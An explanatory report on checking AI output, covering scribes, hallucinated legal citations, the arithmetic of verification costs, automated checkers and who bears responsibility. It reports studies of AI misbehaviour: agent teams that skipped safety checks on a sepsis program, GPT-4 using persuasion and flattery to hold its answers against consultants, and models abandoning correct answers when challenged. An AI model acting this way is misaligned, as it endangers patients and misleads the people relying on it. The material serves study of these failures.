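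AI tools that read medical records can add to the problem. In the Mount Sinai experiment, language models often accepted false advice in hospital discharge notes. A signed note also gives a model no obvious sign of whether a person or an AI scribe wrote a given sentence.

Repeated summarising could make omissions permanent. If one tool reduced a patient's illnesses to "health complications", as Gemma did in the London study, a later tool given only that summary could not restore the missing diagnoses. Giving each tool the original notes would keep errors from accumulating this way, although those notes may already contain a scribe's mistakes.

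Errors by AI scribes are not enough reason for doctors to write every note themselves, because tired doctors also forget symptoms, copy old text and mix up patients. To judge whether a scribe makes records safer, a hospital would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations, both for notes the scribe drafted and for notes doctors wrote without help, and count omissions as well as false statements. Checking only unsigned drafts would show how well the software works, but not how many of its errors doctors catch.

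### When a false statement becomes a source

The patient's false allergy became more credible when a second doctor copied it. Claims about Amsterdam gained credibility in a similar way. The written report repeated inaccurate statements from the police letter of 10 October, sent two weeks earlier. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its key media messages on that report. In November, an assistant chief constable wrote to the Home Affairs Committee that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities.

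The committee says that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam began as answers from Copilot, and that senior officers later quoted them in meetings and in oral evidence. At each step, the claims came from a more authoritative source, until members of Parliament heard them from a chief constable. A council official is less likely to question a letter from a police commander than an answer from a chatbot.

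False references can spread in the same way. Suppose a student wants to use a point about welfare law from Deloitte's original report. She copies the report's footnote to one of Crawford's supposed books instead of citing the report, because a book by a specialist looks like a better source. Another author copies the reference from her thesis. Three documents now cite the book, and someone who searches for its title online to check that it exists will find all three and may conclude that it does.

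AI tools that search the web can spread the invented reference further. A tool looking for work on Australian welfare law might find the student's thesis, a real document, and take the invented book from its bibliography. It would then be repeating an earlier tool's hallucination, much as Google's search summary repeated the April Fool's story about microscopic bees.

Corrections don't fully solve this. Deloitte and DEWR replaced the faulty report, but anyone who had saved the July version still had the false footnotes. The documents that exposed the errors also repeat them. The emails that DEWR released give the full titles of both invented books, with the publisher and page numbers, on a government website. A person who reads the emails will see that the books don't exist, but a search tool could pass only the lines with the titles to a language model, without the context that shows the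 books are invented.

Measuring how often false references spread is also difficult because two documents can cite the same invented work without either having copied the other. Different models might give two authors the same plausible book title, just as they invented the same package names in Churilov's study. To show copying, researchers would need the dates of both documents and more than a matching title, such as the same wrong page number or an identically worded footnote.

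Both routes make it hard to check whether a work exists by searching for its title. The title may appear in many places because authors have copied it, critics have exposed it or several models have invented it. To find out whether Crawford wrote the book, a reader has to look for the book itself, starting with the publisher's catalogue.

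## What checking costs and what it catches

Looking up a book in a publisher's catalogue to confirm that it exists takes minutes. Checking whether a real book supports a claim requires reading the relevant part, and finding out what a report left out may require repeating much of the research. Few organisations have time for every check on every document, so they need to know how many errors each check removes and how long it takes.

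### Existence, support and completeness

An existence check takes about as long for a 200-page judgment as for a two-page one, and a clerk or a program can do it. A support check takes longer and usually needs a person who knows the subject, because somebody has to find the relevant passage and understand it.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors in American court filings into five types: cases that don't exist, names that don't match the reference, wrong page numbers, false quotations and misrepresented rulings. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the three Princeton researchers explain that a database lookup can reveal the first two types. To find the other three, somebody has to open the court's opinion. That takes time and can cost money, because free collections of American opinions are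 incomplete and commercial databases may charge up to $100 per query.

Someone checking an answer for omissions has no citation to start from. A lawyer who wants to know whether a brief omits a binding precedent has to run much the same search as if she were writing the brief herself, and if she finds nothing, she may have searched badly. The check takes less work when there is a fixed list to compare the answer with, such as the consultant's 20 leases.

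### How many errors survive

Suppose a document contains *n* facts and each has a probability *e* of being wrong. Someone checks a share *c* of the facts and notices a share *d* of the errors among them. The expected number of surviving errors is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

and the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*))ⁿ.

For a brief with 40 citations, 2% of which are wrong on average, the formulas give these results:

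| Checking | Expected errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 55% |
| Half the citations, with 80% of errors noticed | 0.48 | 38% |
| All the citations, with 80% of errors noticed | 0.16 | 15% |

Even a lawyer who checks everything and notices 80% of the errors will file a false citation in about one brief in seven. To get below one in twenty, she would have to notice about 94%.

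The detection rate depends on the kind of check. If half of the wrong citations are invented cases and half are false quotations from real ones, checking perfectly whether the case in each of the 40 citations exists gives a detection rate of only 50%. The chance that at least one error remains is then 33%, even though every case left in the brief exists.

The percentages hold only if errors occur independently. If errors cluster, as those of a biased tool do, more briefs will contain none, and those with errors will contain several.

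### When checking uses up the time saved

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, it correspondingly increases their need to check its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that models can't determine whether a statement is true and users can't see how a model reached its answer, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the idea a hypothesis and adds that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more.

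Suppose a lawyer needs 12 hours to research and write a brief with 40 citations. With an AI tool, she has a draft after one hour. Looking up each case takes a minute, and comparing it with the brief takes another eight. Searching for important cases that the tool missed would take another five hours.

| Work done | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft only | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| With existence checks | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours 20 minutes |
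| With support checks as well | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| With a completeness check as well | 12 hours | None |

On these figures, Yuvaraj's claim holds for a lawyer who needs all three checks, but not for one who can safely skip the completeness check. Different times would move the break-even point. A task such as shortening a letter the lawyer wrote herself needs far less checking, because she already knows what it should say.

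The main criticism is that the argument includes no measurements of how lawyers spend their time. It comes from *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. The article also points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. It claims that editing a draft is faster than writing one, even with verification, but gives no timings to support this. It also says that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. This weakens its point that lawyers already verify others' work, because properly checking that a case supports a claim would be extra work for those litigators.

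A reader commented on the article that an invented case can take a long time to check because the lawyer keeps looking for something that doesn't exist. The reader also thought that what AI leaves out is as much of a burden as what it puts in.

Few measured times are available. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 took an average of 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model is old and the doctors were diagnosing rather than writing documents, so the result is little help in estimating how much time a lawyer would save today.

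Yuvaraj's claim that the cost of checking rises with efficiency is harder to accept than the claim that checking is expensive. Checking a citation is worthwhile if it takes less time than *e* × *d* × *L*, where *e* is the share of citations that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors the lawyer notices and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, measured in the same units. If a support check takes eight minutes, 2% of citations are wrong and the lawyer notices 80% of errors, the check is worthwhile when the loss from an error would be more than 500 minutes, or just over eight hours. With a tool that gets only 0.5% wrong, the loss would have to be more than 33 hours. Better tools therefore make routine checks less worthwhile unless the loss from each error also grows. This is consistent with an economic model in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), in which users of a cheaper but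 riskier AI model make up for the risk by checking more.

Courts have raised the cost of an error well above eight hours in some cases, including the Mississippi fee dispute.

AI can also increase the total work of checking by making it easy to add citations. Liu and her co-authors gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to verify. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

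LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's view that automated checkers may have the same flaws as the tools they check, so using software to do the checking may not weaken the paradox much.

### Asking the model that gave the answer

The easiest automated check is to ask the model whether it is sure. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of what happens when professionals try this. They followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

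When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 added statistics and analysis in support of it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised more care, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

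Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator, reasonably objects that the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. If several brands were defensible investments, a model that kept the same answer was not necessarily wrong, and a business student might have done the same. A count of persuasive tactics also doesn't show how often a consultant dropped a sound objection.

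Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which models often gave up a correct answer when someone challenged it, even with an invalid argument. Whether a model keeps or changes its answer when challenged therefore doesn't show whether the original answer was right.

Whether a follow-up question helps probably depends on whether the model already has the information it needs. Okumura's follow-up question worked on scenarios that contained everything the models needed, but it couldn't have supplied a court decision that a model had never learned. Randazzo and his co-authors advise people to check facts outside the chat, and employers to run separate AI "judge agents" that criticise the first model's output.

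### Automatic citation checkers

Liu and her co-authors tested whether AI can check legal citations by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs. The briefs date from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could write with language models, and the researchers added examples of rulings that AI had summarised. The full set has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. They used the 390 excerpts in the test set to compare models that answered directly with agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

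| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right | False alarms per 100 errors, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answering directly | 58.2% | 36.9% | 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 20 |

Searching helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but most of its flags were still wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A court clerk with two minutes per brief might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer about to file might prefer GPT-5. Real briefs contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a smaller share of either tool's flags would be right.

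The agent using GPT-5 found 95.2% of false quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The last figure is low partly because 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in commercial databases.

Models also miss wrong page citations when they are given the text, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal writing and the text of the page it cited, or the whole document if it cited no page. The models detected 93% to 100% of citations that pointed to a different case. When only the page was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right subject even if it didn't support the claim, as the skin specialists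 did with CORA's citations. Some of these misses may not be errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the study's labels.

Models that caught more citations to the wrong page often raised more false alarms. For court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of these errors and wrongly flagged 4.1% of sound citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. Telling models to check that the cited page itself supports the claim improved detection by 7 to 36 percentage points but also increased false alarms.

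Imperfect checkers can still save time. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of wrong pages in court opinions and flagged 13.1% of sound citations. In a brief with 40 citations, one of them to the wrong page, it would flag about five sound citations and have about a 60% chance of flagging the wrong one. A lawyer who opened only the flagged cases would check five or six instead of 40, but she would have about a 40% chance of filing the error.

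Even checking whether a source exists goes wrong when a program treats an incomplete database as complete. The Princeton test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it looked for them elsewhere. The same problem affects academic references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), researchers had another model search the web for 75 references that their program had marked as invented. The model judged eight to be real.

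Long documents also take many steps to check. The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation, and often repeated searches that had already failed. It reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of excerpts, and more than a third of the misses the researchers analysed happened because it ran out of steps. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations, which would take over 4,000 steps at that rate. The agent also found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs that their human authors had missed.

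Buyers of commercial checkers often can't see figures like these. *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that many systems for checking academic references are closed, so outsiders can't examine how they work or reproduce their results. A law firm could test a product itself by changing some page numbers and quotations in an old brief and counting how many of the changes it finds.

### A second AI as checker

Some systems check every factual claim in an answer, not only its citations. Researchers evaluating these systems often count each flagged claim as an error and each accepted claim as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested that assumption by checking the flagged claims by hand.

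GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory, in six or seven sentences each. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into individual claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims GPT-4.1-mini flagged, up to three times. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of retrieving the passages, which produced 1,920 answers and 606 initial flags.

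| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim | 50 | 8% |
| The claim came from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A hospital that trusted the flags would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The false flags also did harm because they required GPT-5.4 to "correct" statements that were already right. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

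The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the errors that the audit later confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages exclude errors that no run flagged. Repeating the check is cheap, as each run cost less than two US cents per question, but that excludes the time of the doctor who confirmed the errors.

Most of the errors were near misses. The 284 flags came from 59 distinct errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. To look for errors the checker had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five mistakes. All five were near misses, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute where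 the guideline gives 170. Masimov and colleagues say a simple program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Their headline figure is more encouraging, with real errors remaining in 1.7% of final answers, but it counts only claims that the checker was still flagging at the end. Each answer had about seven accepted claims, so a 3.2% error rate would leave an unnoticed mistake in roughly one answer in five if the mistakes were independent.

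Adding a second AI checker helped only modestly. GPT-5.4 judged the same flags using the same passages, and agreed with 234 of the 284 correct flags but also with 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. If the system had acted only on flags that both models supported, the share that were real errors would have risen from 47% to 61%, but it would have ignored 50 real errors.

Extra checkers help less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each notice 80% of the errors in the brief with 40 citations. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of errors, and the chance that the brief still contains one falls from 15% with one checker to 3% with two. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 both wrote the answers and judged them, so it may have missed some errors for the same reasons it made them.

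The accepted claims that the doctor reviewed were wrong more often when the two models disagreed. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it didn't dispute. The numbers are small and one doctor made all the judgments, but a hospital with little time for human review could sensibly start with the claims its checkers disagree on.

Additional AI checking can fail to improve results. *Sherlock* (2025), which compares ways of verifying work done by AI agents, found that a more expensive check could add little accuracy or even reduce it, because redundant checks sometimes gave conflicting verdicts. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of problems with a check near the end of the job, covering 4% of their steps. With a check at every fifth step, covering 21% of steps, they solved 75.0%. The difference is small, but the extra checks brought no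 benefit.

### False assurances

A checker may see a citation program's report that it has verified every case, or a colleague's note that the figures are correct. Liu and Gao tested how AI models treat such assurances, using software code instead of documents. They collected 916 pairs of functions, each with a version containing a security flaw and a repaired version, and asked models from four companies to judge whether the code was safe.

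The researchers also gave the models notes from a program that analyses code, but falsified some of the notes. Some false notes listed a missing safety check as present (false assurances), and others listed a check in the repaired code as missing (false alarms). False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

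This resembles an error of omission in people. It suggests that a firm using several AI tools in sequence should check their all-clears more carefully than their warnings, since a later tool will probably examine the warnings anyway.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The instruction that worked best at first, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, failed on new code. Adding a separate checking step worked better. The model compared each note with the code, then saw which notes had failed before making its main judgment. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

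### Agents that check less in teams

Dividing work among several agents can also reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases, but also to stay within a cost limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and savings. In each team, a manager divided the job among eight coders.

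With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

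The researchers used another model to read the agents' records. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the safety gap between the two, though the link was weaker on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else.

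Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and could change anyone's work.

The study used only Claude models, and its tasks involved trading off safety against cost, not checking facts. But its result fits the Mississippi case, where two lawyers signed each side's filings and neither had looked up the citations. An agent or person assigned to review one part may do it well while nobody checks the whole.

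### Judging first and slowing down

Checks on a tool's output come after the user has seen it, when a fluent explanation or plausible citation may already have persuaded them. Some designs try to prevent this by making users commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. Others add a pause, a checklist or a question about why the advice might be wrong. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots used versions of them long before chatbots existed.

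Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions, according to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). In five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. Checking whether a short document supports an answer often takes less effort, but checking whether the answer leaves anything out rarely does.

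Some doctors say they already work this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described forming their own view of a case before using a language model to challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews can't show whether these accounts are accurate. The skin specialists who answered alone first still gave up some right answers when CORA contradicted them.

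*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas. A doctor who uses such a system has no independent diagnosis to compare with the system's.

Judging a case before seeing the tool's answer takes up the time that the tool was supposed to save. If a doctor takes nine minutes to reach a diagnosis alone and two minutes to review the tool's suggestion, she needs 11 minutes per patient. She may make fewer mistakes, but she will see fewer patients. A lawyer who wrote her own brief before reading the AI's draft would save no time. A quicker method is to write down only the main conclusion first, or a list of points that any good answer must cover. With such a list, the lawyer can also see at once if the draft omits a case she expected.

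People also dislike the stricter designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The versions that reduced it most were often the ones users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Hospital staff might start typing "none" into the box for objections, and the step would then delay them without reducing over-reliance.

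The benefit isn't guaranteed even when people follow the procedure. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. A hospital considering such a design should therefore test it on its own staff with some deliberately wrong advice, and record how long each decision takes and how many errors the staff catch.

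## Who is responsible for checking

Four parties could check an AI tool's answer before anyone acts on it: the person who signs the document, that person's employer, the buyer of the work and the company that made the tool. Courts put the duty mainly on the person who signs. Judges have applied this rule to lawyers hundreds of times, so responsibility is clearest in law. The rules for doctors, consultants and officials are vaguer.

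### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims, to the best of her knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. The US District Court for the District of Kansas applied the rule in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case involving many ChatGPT fabrications. Judge Julie Robinson held that a lawyer can't delegate this duty and that good faith is no defence, because the test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document.

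Federal courts disagree about whether a judge can sanction lawyers for honest mistakes when the other side has not asked for sanctions. Robinson fined careless lawyers without finding bad faith, but she notes that the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, requires a finding of bad faith. Castel found bad faith in the Mata case because the lawyers kept defending the invented cases after Avianca had exposed them. A New York lawyer who admits the error at once may therefore avoid a fine that a Kansas lawyer would pay for the same brief.

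English lawyers who research with AI have a similar duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Sharp (2025) described this duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a ruling on two cases in which lawyers had used AI, or were suspected of using it, and had put false material before a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work.

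One of the two cases shows why confirming that a source exists isn't enough. A barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision. The section is real, but it says the council "may" do so. Only checking the claim against the section's wording would have caught the error, whether or not an AI tool wrote the sentence.

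The Supreme Court of Florida stated this duty explicitly in *In re* (2026). Under a rule in force since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including people without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". An older clause, on whether there are good grounds for the document, is limited to the signer's knowledge and belief. The new clause has no such limit, so, read literally, even an innocent mistake violates it. Judges may impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

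The Florida court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI, because several had adopted different requirements. In heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026), a lawyer objects to disclosure rules because standard law-firm software now includes AI, so almost every document would need a label. Such labels would do little to help a judge decide which filings to examine closely.

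These rules cover the three levels of checking unevenly:

| Rule | Existence check | Support check | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, as Robinson applied it | Required | Required | Not stated |
| Florida's new clause | Required | Partly, through "accurately cited" | Not stated |
| English professional rules | Required | Required | Only for relevant law the lawyer knows about |

English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases and statutes "of which the lawyer is aware". If an AI tool leaves out an important precedent and the solicitor has never heard of it, she hasn't broken that rule, although she may have been incompetent.

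Florida's clause covers only legal authorities, but AI tools can invent evidence too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT made up. In Florida, a judge would have to address invented testimony under the older good-grounds clause.

### Five lawyers, one brief

In the Kansas case, a judge divided blame among several people who had signed the same document. Lexos, which owned patents on changing the image of a website cursor, was suing the retailer Overstock. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of a key term. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help Lexos. In one request, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion.

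That request specified the conclusion, and ChatGPT produced law to support it. The brief contained 11 numbered sets of errors, including a case that doesn't exist, invented quotations from real cases and a real decision that supported the opposite conclusion. Robinson observed that the false authorities were strong and closely matched the dispute. Seth told the court that his mother and aunt were dying at the time and that he had meant to check the citations.

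Five lawyers signed, and none of them checked.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Used ChatGPT and didn't tell the others | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer and head of the partner firm | Didn't read it | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Worked on another motion and didn't read it | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer | Read it on the day it was due but didn't look up the cases | $1,000 |
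| Junior lawyer | Made small edits on instructions | None |

Robinson found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 and admonished them publicly, but she set the penalties according to how much each was at fault. Seth also lost his permission to appear in the case and had to report himself to disciplinary authorities. The two senior lawyers who hadn't read the brief paid three times as much as the local lawyer, who had read it, acknowledged his duty and expressed remorse. Robinson considered the junior lawyer's position "untenable" because his superiors had told him not to review the substance of a far more experienced colleague's work.

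In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware went further, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. A local lawyer in a similar position in Kansas paid $1,000, and the two in Mississippi paid $1,000 each and were removed from the case.

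All these local lawyers had the same duty, and the judges differed only on the penalty for neglecting it. The Delaware result rewards candour, which helps a court to repair the damage. But if courts are also more lenient when a local lawyer receives a draft late, he has less reason to insist on seeing it in time to check it. Courts require a local signature because they don't know the visiting lawyer. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, writes that local lawyers in his Pennsylvania court swear to ensure that out-of-town colleagues follow the rules, which a lawyer who only passes on a document can't do.

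### The employer

A law firm can't meet its duty just by banning AI. In the Kansas case, the lead lawyer's firm had a ban, and both of its senior lawyers relied on the ban in their defence. Robinson replied that a ban without training, enforcement or a checking procedure would not prevent a repeat, particularly since it didn't bind lawyers from other firms. She ordered the firm's head to put procedures in place and file a certificate describing them.

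She drew on Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It advises law firm managers to set clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply. ABA opinions aren't binding, but state authorities and judges often follow them. In England, Sharp went beyond advice and called for "practical and effective measures" from heads of chambers (groups of barristers) and managing partners. At future hearings of this kind, the court can ask whether these leaders have taken such measures.

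Courts can punish firms, but don't always do so. In a second Delaware case, a Court of Chancery dispute over the payment of legal fees, a brief contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented statements of law. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) ordered the lawyer who signed the brief and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she shouldn't punish them. Under that court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. In November she fined the lawyer $2,500 but decided not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

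Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of the search tool Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will had already written that a lawyer can't satisfy the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". After the other side exposed the errors, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements, so it would still have misled readers about what the cases decided.

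Opinion 512 also lets lawyers check less in some circumstances. Vaquill AI (2026) quotes its warning that using output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification" could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The law firm Joseph Hollander reproduces a passage saying that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer's experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. For example, a lawyer might check a tool's summaries of a few documents against the originals, find them accurate and then trust it with the rest.

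However, checking a few documents proves little. If a lawyer checks 20 contract summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Testing a tool on leases also wouldn't show whether it misreads guarantees. Legal tools produce false citations too. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight false citations from a tool described as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026). The advice is reasonable for sorting thousands of documents, where a few errors may do little harm, but it is a poor guide for citations in a brief, because a lawyer can look up each one.

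### The buyer of the work

Clients rarely have a formal duty to check their lawyers' work, but they bear much of the loss when nobody does. In the Kansas case, Robinson refused to let Lexos replace its false authorities with real ones. Without the false citations, the brief cited only three cases. Lexos therefore had almost no law to support its answer to a motion against its only technical expert, although its lawyers had made the mistake.

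A small fine for a lawyer can come with a much larger loss for the client. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a case in which Magistrate Judge Cousins fined a lawyer $250 over hallucinated citations and referred him to a disciplinary committee. The judge also found him unfit to represent the group on whose behalf he was suing and threw out the requests to approve their settlement.

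Companies and governments can protect themselves through contracts. In March 2024, the UK government published Procurement Policy Note 02/24, which includes sample questions that public buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI. If a supplier discloses where it used AI, the buyer can examine those passages first. But disclosure depends on the supplier being honest and knowing what its own staff do. Deloitte didn't tell its Australian client about all its uses of AI, and it issued its refund only after outsiders had found the errors.

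A contract can also make the supplier prove that it has checked. For instance, a department could require a copy of every cited page, test 20 references at random and withhold payment if any turn out to be false. The test would take a few hours and wouldn't depend on whether the supplier had admitted using AI. It wouldn't show whether the report had left out an important study, so the department would also need someone who knows the subject.

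Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, among other things. Professional negligence usually comes under a separate policy, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for such policies. A consulting firm whose policy contained that kind of clause might itself have to pay for an AI-assisted mistake. This gives the firm a reason to check the AI's work, but also to hide that it used AI.

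### The tool's maker

The courts in these cases did not penalize the company that made the tool. Rule 11 applies to the people who present a document to the court, so a judge cannot use it to fine OpenAI or a legal publisher. A lawyer could sue the maker for selling a defective product, but software companies usually use their contracts to limit such claims and to tell users to verify the output.

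The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective tool could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The patient in the blood thinner example might therefore have a claim, but a client who lost a lawsuit because of an invented precedent would not.

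A good reason to give the makers of AI tools some of the responsibility is that they can reduce errors for every user at once, whereas a lawyer who checks a citation protects only one client. But makers don't know how a customer will use an answer, which is an argument against making them pay for every error. For example, a wrong threshold may be harmless in a student's notes but fatal if a doctor relies on it to write a prescription.

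### Doctors and the right to review

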